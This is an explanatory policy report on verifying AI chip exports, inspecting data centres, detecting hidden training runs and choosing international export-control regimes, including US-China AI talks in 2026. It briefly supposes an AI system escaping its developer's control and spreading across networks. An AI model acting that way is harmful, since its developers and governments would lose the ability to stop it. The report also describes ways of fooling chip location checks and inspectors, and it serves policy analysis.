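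Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have already built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald think such a system could be running in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

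The main weakness is that honest replies vary in speed, so the time limit has to allow for slow ones. Each spare millisecond lets an attacker move the chip another 100 kilometres and relay its replies over fast fibre. In a simulation in *5G CATS*, honest replies over an ordinary 5G connection took between 27 and 57 milliseconds, and a chip 1,000 kilometres from where it should have been passed almost every check. With a radio inside the chip's package and a faster type of 5G, the system rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres. The simulation covered one chip on an otherwise idle network, so the system might do worse in a busy data centre.

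In the simulation, the time limit rejected about one honest reply in a thousand. If a single rejection had disabled a chip permanently, 11 of 20 honest chips would have stopped working within 1,000 checks. The design instead lets each successful check keep a chip running for a short period, and flags a chip as suspicious only after nine failures in 1,000 checks.

An attacker could also extract the key with laboratory equipment and leave a decoy to answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to prevent this by identifying chips from tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes a chip's processors race one another and records the order in which they finish. Among 24 Nvidia H200s, it identified the right chip in 98.8 per cent of single tests, and every time when it used the better of two. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds,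 and a 1 per cent variation in that time could hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel have also yet to show that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature.

Whether chipmakers can do this at scale is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately it could meet the requirements. Nvidia has since announced that some cloud companies outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking chips' identity and location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs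 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips.

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence legislation, along with the MATCH Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, in which a researcher soon found a serious flaw. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly does not require a kill switch. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each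 chip to verify a licence before connecting, which gives critics some reason to see location checks as a first step towards stricter controls.

These systems would give American officials evidence about foreign buyers. Other members of a regime would need the results too, and would have to trust landmarks that an American company runs. Whoever controls a landmark can falsify its timings, so members might insist on running their own landmarks.

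### Inspecting data centres

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, conclude that timed signals work best when combined with a few physical inspections. Before a visit, the operator sends inspectors its delivery records, a map of its server racks and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors choose a random sample, find those machines and compare them with the records.

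Data centre operators can deceive inspectors. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with Supermicro set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines already sent to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check people's credentials in advance and confirm that the sampled machines work, ideally by having each chip sign a message with its cryptographic key.

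A small random sample can expose large-scale diversion. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes a missing one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Nvidia reportedly found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors, leaving about 37 per cent unaccounted for. Ten chips drawn at random from a full list would have included a missing one about 99 times in 100. If only 1 per cent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding a missing one.

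As an alternative to visits, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials name chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate for checking. Officials could also inspect chips by live video, but an operator could use AI to fake the feed, so the inspector would have to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

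Random sampling depends on a complete list of chips, which does not exist. Even a complete list of American exports would leave out chips that Chinese companies make. American proposals mostly concern chips abroad, but a reciprocal regime would also have to let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

### Finding a hidden training run

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and cooling. Satellite images and power records can therefore help a government find an undeclared site, but they are much less useful for showing what a declared site is doing.

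Suppose a cluster has 550,000 chips, like SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and each performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. At full speed, the cluster would pass the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about two days. Real training would take longer, but a run of that size could still take only a small part of the year. An inspector could not tell from the electricity meter whether the data centre was training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

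Usage records offer more detail. Under the method Avellar and Grunewald describe, a cloud provider calculates each customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of capacity used and the time. The provider checks this total against its bills and reports it to officials twice a year. A customer could avoid scrutiny by dividing its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. The method also relies on providers to report honestly, which they may not do if their own government is running a secret project.

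Other proposals would test the chips directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip responds too slowly, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about its workload.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to run computations that protect each side's private information. The Oxford group thinks this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Governments would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the verification hardware during manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor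 Manufacturing* finds that no single defence against such tampering is sufficient and suggests having neutral third parties check the chips.

Even a perfect check on training would miss the gains a developer can get by spending more computing power on running a finished model.

### Checking users, weights and capabilities

No outside body yet audits developers' records of who uses their hosted models. The closest established practice is auditing exporters' checks on their customers. An auditor could start with a sample of accounts that have access to a listed model, compare the names with company registers, and check whether the developer had investigated suspicious owners. Comparing the model's total output with the recorded accounts might also reveal unrecorded users. But a front company could pass the audit, and so could a stolen account like the one the suspected ShinyHunters criminals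 used.

Security inspections could assess how well a developer protects its weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility designed to withstand the most capable states, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. RAND says governments could build one now with proven technology, though its limited connections and fixed software would make it unsuitable for most commercial use. Ordinary security was well below this standard in 2024, when Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which should probably stop criminal gangs. An inspector could confirm that a facility met an agreed level, but could not rule out that someone had copied the weights earlier.

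Shared model tests could help members agree which models to control. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, which shows that two governments can test a model together. However, testers can assess only the version they receive, so a developer, or a government protecting one, could submit a weaker model than the one the developer uses. To rule this out, testers would need to match the tested weights to those on the developer's servers. They would also need reliable access, which even Britain could not take for granted when the White House asked to test American models first.

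### Why nuclear inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants partly by accounting for their nuclear material. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb. Seals and cameras help inspectors notice if someone moves material between visits.

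Accounting for nuclear material works because nobody can copy plutonium. Anyone who steals some leaves less behind, and the amount needed for a bomb changes little over time. Accounting is also possible for chips, since each can be in only one place. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the number of chips needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as training methods improve, so a cluster too small to worry about this year may be a concern in two years.

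Accounting doesn't work for model weights because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. Hosted use leaves even less to count, because answering a question uses up none of the model, and the main evidence of who asked it is a log that the supplier keeps.

Before 1991 the IAEA's nuclear inspectors concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency now considers a much wider range of information about each country. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would risk missing secret ones.

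The IAEA's full inspections apply mainly to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and only at some sites. An AI regime would need to inspect the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI programmes, so it would require more of them than the nuclear system does.

### Proposals for an international inspectorate

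Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of government AI testing bodies. It would begin with shared model tests, then develop common safeguards, and later try out data-centre audits. A separate agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of AI. Access to chips gives countries a reason to accept inspections, but that reason will weaken if China can supply good chips without such conditions.

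*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. A jointly run technical body would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and request access if they did not match. Daley uses the example to show the difficulties of verification, and says that a real regime would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips.

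AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies to watch employees at work. It argues that this could already verify detailed limits on AI development, including a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. Such inspections need no new hardware, but they are probably the most intrusive way to verify compliance.

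### Inspections can reveal secrets

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to argue that access that reassures one government can expose another's weaknesses. An inspector checking for a secret training run might learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, which sites do military work, and how a company trains its best models. Inspectors could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A government that fears this will restrict access, and its rival, now less certain, will demand more.

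AI Frontiers replies that AI companies already leak so much intellectual property that foreign inspectors might make little difference. That may be true of some trade secrets, but the argument is weak for data centres that also do military work.

A better reply is to design checks that reveal as little as possible. From a location check, the inspector learns roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to confirm what inspectors collected and kept. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole regime against a determined state.

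### How much certainty is enough?

Some scholars doubt that a broad regime can work before verification methods mature, and some doubt that those methods ever will. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that the problems of verifying limits on AI may have no technical solution. It also finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of relying on reputation to secure compliance. It has no standing inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after joining.

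Supporters of partial checks answer that earlier agreements worked without certainty about compliance. The American and Soviet missile agreements of 1972 relied mainly on satellites and other national intelligence. The supplier regimes have lasted for decades without inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald argue that each imperfect check still makes evasion more expensive, and that several together are harder to get around.

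The history of nuclear test bans supports both sides. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not the science. Weak verification kept them from agreeing on a complete ban, but they still signed a treaty that year. It left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

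How much certainty governments need also depends on what they have promised. If members of a supplier group agree to keep a model from a third country and one of them cheats, the others lose some of the four to eight months that the control might have gained. Intelligence, customer records and occasional inspections may be enough to verify that kind of agreement. If two rivals agree to limit their own training runs, and one believes that a secret run could give the other a lasting advantage, it will want to detect the run before the model is finished. No method available in 2026 can reliably detect a secret run inside a rival's data centres.

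## Choosing a regime for frontier AI capabilities

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from someone has to decide how many other governments to include in its export controls. Each new member removes a possible supplier, but a larger group takes longer to agree, and outsiders keep improving their own models in the meantime.

### How much delay a control buys

For a group of states, the outsiders' lag, L, is that of the best supplier that has not joined, and the time before the control takes effect, d, includes the negotiations:

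delay = max(0, L − d) months.

The delay cannot fall below zero, because a control that comes too late simply denies nothing.

A hypothetical example shows why membership matters. The leading state's closest competitor is an ally three months behind, a rival state's developers are seven months behind, and everyone else is at least 24 months behind. If the leading state acts alone, it can act at once, but the target can buy from the ally after three months. If the ally joins a small group, the target must wait seven months, until it can buy from the rival. If the rival also joins, in a consensus regime, the target must wait at least two years, but the members need two and a half years to agree.

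| Who applies the control (invented figures, in months) | Lag, L | Time to agree, d | Delay | Delay with rules settled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Small group | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Consensus regime | 24 | 30 | 0 | 24 |

Widening the group is worthwhile only if it adds more months to the lag than to the negotiations. Moving from one state to the small group adds four months to the lag and two to the negotiations. Moving from the small group to the consensus regime adds 17 months to the lag but 28 to the negotiations, so the consensus regime's control comes into force six months after outsiders have caught up.

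Members could instead agree on the rule before any such model exists, so that a licence requirement applies from the day of release. The consensus regime would then do best and the single state worst. But members would still need one 30-month negotiation, and any model released during that time would not be controlled.

They would also need a way to raise the threshold without another long negotiation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its computation threshold without full parliamentary approval. An international regime could give an expert panel the same power, but every government with a veto would first have to give up its veto over the threshold.

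A state can also act alone and let others join. With the figures above, the leading state imposes its control at once and the ally matches it two months later, before the ally's developers catch up. The target then waits the full seven months, two months longer than if the two states had waited to act together. Controls on chipmaking equipment developed roughly this way, with the United States acting in October 2022 and Japan and the Netherlands following in 2023.

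The real figures for AI models are less favourable to groups of allies than those in the example. Most estimates put outsiders four to eight months behind American developers, and the closest outsiders are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski report that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China. Adding Japan or Germany to an American control on models would therefore add few months to the lag. Even a Wassenaar control would leave the lag at four to eight months, because China is not a member. Only a regime that included China could produce a lag close to the 24 months in the example.

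The formula also leaves out leaks and costs. If half the buyers the small group refuses get the model anyway through careless members, the group's five months of delay fall to about two and a half, less than the three months from a single state that leaks nothing. Exporters start losing sales as soon as a control applies, even if it comes too late to delay anyone.

Legitimacy and retaliation are harder to measure in months. A control that other countries regard as fair should be easier to enforce in their ports and data centres. Retaliation can deprive the controlling state of something it needs. After the American remote-access rule of November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States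 was then about to expire.

### Unilateral control

The Trump administration comes closest to this position. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year" and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The argument has three premises:

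1. The state that hosts the developers can act at once. Critics object that such speed punishes allies, who lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. But a state can exempt allies in advance without giving them a veto. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers keep access open during a suspension for allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders.

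2. Nobody beyond the state's reach can supply a comparable model soon enough to defeat the control. Most measurements put the American lead well below Trump's estimate, and for some skills it may be close to zero. Still, four months is much longer than one government needs to act.

3. A lead protects the state better than an agreement with its rivals would. The difficulty is that a rival under pressure has less reason to cooperate on accidents that could harm both sides. So far China has kept talking, and Xi received Trump in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule. Its threat of countermeasures suggests that this patience has limits.

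### A small group of suppliers

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein made this case in 2022 with their proposal for a regime of "techno-democracies". A Spanish diplomat who has attended more than 30 plenary meetings of the existing regimes, de Salazar Serantes (2024), in *Multilateral export controls*, wants a formal mechanism linking EU members with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Canada. Their case rests on these premises:

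1. Allies control supplies that the leading state cannot replace. This is true of chipmaking machines but not of frontier models, since no ally trains one. The group can still affect models indirectly. Its members can slow Chinese developers by withholding equipment, and they can guard the data centres from which an American model's weights might leak.

2. Governments that see the same threat can agree quickly. The record is weaker than the invented two months, because the three governments took about eleven months to put their controls on chipmaking equipment in place. That was fast enough for lithography, where Chinese companies were years behind, but it is longer than the measured lag for models. A group that wanted to control models would have to settle its rules beforehand.

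3. Leaving a rival out costs less than giving it a veto. De Salazar Serantes accepts that a closed group may encourage a parallel market, in which non-members trade under guidelines of their own. He therefore wants the new mechanism to work alongside the four existing regimes, so that its members keep negotiating with Russia and China there while adopting stricter controls among themselves.

### A broad consensus regime

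György Molnár, head of Wassenaar's secretariat, defends this model, as did the EU at the United Nations in 2022. According to de Salazar Serantes, some member governments would go further and admit every important supplier and transit country, whatever its politics.

1. When nearly every supplier applies a control, a refused buyer has few places to go. For AI this would require admitting China, which would then have a veto. Supporters can answer that an agreement is firmer when all the relevant powers have accepted it. De Salazar Serantes thinks this holds in many international forums but not always in export control regimes, where political quarrels and commercial rivalry have often outweighed the benefits of a wide membership.

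2. Governments apply rules more faithfully if they helped to write them. Russia is an obvious counterexample, since most members regard its invasion of Ukraine as a breach of Wassenaar's principles. However, countries as different as Singapore and China have copied parts of the Wassenaar list without joining, which suggests that governments value the rules even where they disagree about the politics.

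3. Members can agree before outsiders catch up. This is the weakest premise, since adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take three years. De Salazar Serantes recalls heads of delegation spending nearly half their time on a two-page public statement. In 2024 CSIS described an effort to bring advanced AI applications into the Wassenaar framework, but the 2025 plenary announced no control on AI. Advance rules are the best answer, though Russia would have to accept those too.

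### A universal agreement that includes China

Several researchers want one set of rules for all the main AI powers. Belfield, for example, proposes an international agency and a chip agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global "pause button" that would stop training runs above an agreed amount of computation, using limits built into chips, a worldwide chip registry and production quotas. China also calls for universal rules, but mainly to protect access to technology.

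1. Some dangers from AI threaten every country, whoever builds the system. Governments disagree about how serious those dangers are. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he also said that "we have to be careful", and two governments can agree to prevent an outcome that would hurt both without agreeing how likely it is.

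2. No agreement can contain those dangers without China. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90 per cent. The same figure suggests that a deal between two governments might be enough at first. Other countries would matter more as the cost of reaching a given capability fell.

3. States would have a reason to join and could check on one another. But the incentive of access to advanced chips may fade, and secret training runs are still hard to detect. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the political will, institutions and technology for their plan may not exist yet. Governments could begin with commitments that need less trust, such as warning each other of accidents.

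### How the danger changes the argument

The case for a universal agreement is weaker for **offensive cyber skill**, because the major powers' own intelligence services want this capability. Delaying its spread by a few months is also valuable, since defenders can use the time to repair flaws. The best approach is for one state to impose controls quickly and allies to join later, provided that allied defenders keep access to the controlled AI.

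**Help with biological weapons** is different because most governments, including China's, have reason to fear a terrorist with a pathogen. China and Russia are both parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. A short delay helps less here, since vaccines usually take longer to develop and distribute than software fixes. One published model could also make everyone else's restraint ineffective. A regime would therefore work better with more members, and they would need rules on publishing model weights as well as exporting them.

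Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, undermines the case for denying foreigners access to models at all. The danger begins when a developer trains or runs the system, which could happen in California. Export controls would reduce this risk only if they gave the leading state time to slow development and it used that time.

Export controls triggered by measured capabilities also come late. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer limits on training computation because tests can miss unknown dangers and often happen only after training. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could in theory perform that many operations in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to know of a run before it started.

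### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). At their September summit in Washington, the two sides agreed in writing to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

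The White House fact sheet contained nearly the same commitments, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The fact sheet used the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence". Neither government promised to limit its own models or exports, and Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

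According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping humans in command of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

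Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "strategic stability" between them.

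The most specific result was an oral agreement between the leaders, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

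The written commitments are modest, but an incident channel could matter a great deal if a model escaped its developer's control and spread to the other country's networks. The channel would not help settle the dispute over denial. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States was tightening its limits on chips and remote access, and that cooperation on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

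### What China proposes

China bases its proposals on equal access to AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and supported United Nations talks on an international AI institution. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

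China has made a similar argument about export controls in general. In 2022 it brought a resolution on peaceful uses of technology to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 88 votes to 54, with 31 abstentions. Its supporters affirmed the "inalienable right of all States" to exchange technology for peaceful purposes, and called for "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" to deal with proliferation. The supporters included Iran, North Korea and Syria, as well as Russia and South Africa, which each belong to three of the existing regimes.

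De Salazar Serantes considers universal membership of an export control regime unworkable. The text leaves the hardest question unresolved, because a government that wants to refuse a sale can always doubt that the sale has a peaceful purpose.

Belfield's chip agreement would require large concessions from both sides. Beijing could accept certification as a condition of buying chips only if the United States submitted to the same inspections. Washington would also have to sell China chips it now withholds. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so neither change looks likely soon.

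### Combining a small group with a broad agreement

Governments can use different regimes for different dangers. A small group could deny cyber capabilities to hostile intelligence services, while a broader agreement that included China covered accidents, biological misuse and testing methods. The two arrangements would need separate rules. For example, a government that warned another about an escaped model would want assurance that the recipient would not use the details to justify a new export ban.

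The main objection is that China may refuse to cooperate in one forum with governments that are trying to hold it back in another. The evidence from November 2026 is mixed, since the talks went ahead within days of the new controls but produced no major breakthrough. Cooperation is more likely to survive if the small group publishes narrow criteria and controls particular capabilities than if it tries to slow Chinese AI in general.

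A small group of countries might also act first, before any wider agreement. Belfield sketches a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at secure shared facilities, with chips as an incentive to take part. Agreements with adversaries would come in its last phase. The project would give allies a say in how developers build the most capable models, which no export licence does. But China might see it as an attempt to lock in a lead and respond by speeding up its own AI development.

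### Guaranteed access in exchange for matching controls

An ally has more reason to adopt an American export control if it gets something in return. The United States already drops its licence requirement for quantum computers and some other items going to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS reports that experts see such exceptions as the future of export controls, but warns that Washington may return to unilateral measures if its partners do not match American controls.

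A similar bargain for frontier models might require an ally to license any onward transfer of weights above an agreed threshold, check who owns the companies that use the weights, and report diversion. In return, the United States would drop its licence requirement for users in that country and promise to consult the ally before any suspension. The ally's rules would already be in force when a new model appeared, so the time to agree in the formula would be close to zero. An ally confident of its access would also have less reason to fund a substitute or buy from China.

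Woodward and Rogoyski compare such guarantees to the security-of-supply agreements that governments make for energy and defence. They want published criteria for any restriction, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. They also think dependent countries can bargain with assets such as the Netherlands' lithography machines and Taiwan's chip factories. Countries outside the group could have a lighter version. De Salazar Serantes suggests that they endorse a statement of principles in return for investment, technology or training.

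The promise is hard to make credible. An administration that could give Anthropic 90 minutes to comply could suspend a guarantee just as quickly, and the models belong to private companies that may change their terms or go out of business. Congress could make the guarantee harder to withdraw by writing it into law. An ally could also hold a copy of the weights in its own secure facility, though each extra copy gives thieves another target.

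Hostile users would also benefit from a promise of advance notice, because they could hurry to finish their work before the cutoff. The guarantee would be safer if it covered only named defenders, such as hospitals and power companies, and let the government cut off other accounts at once.
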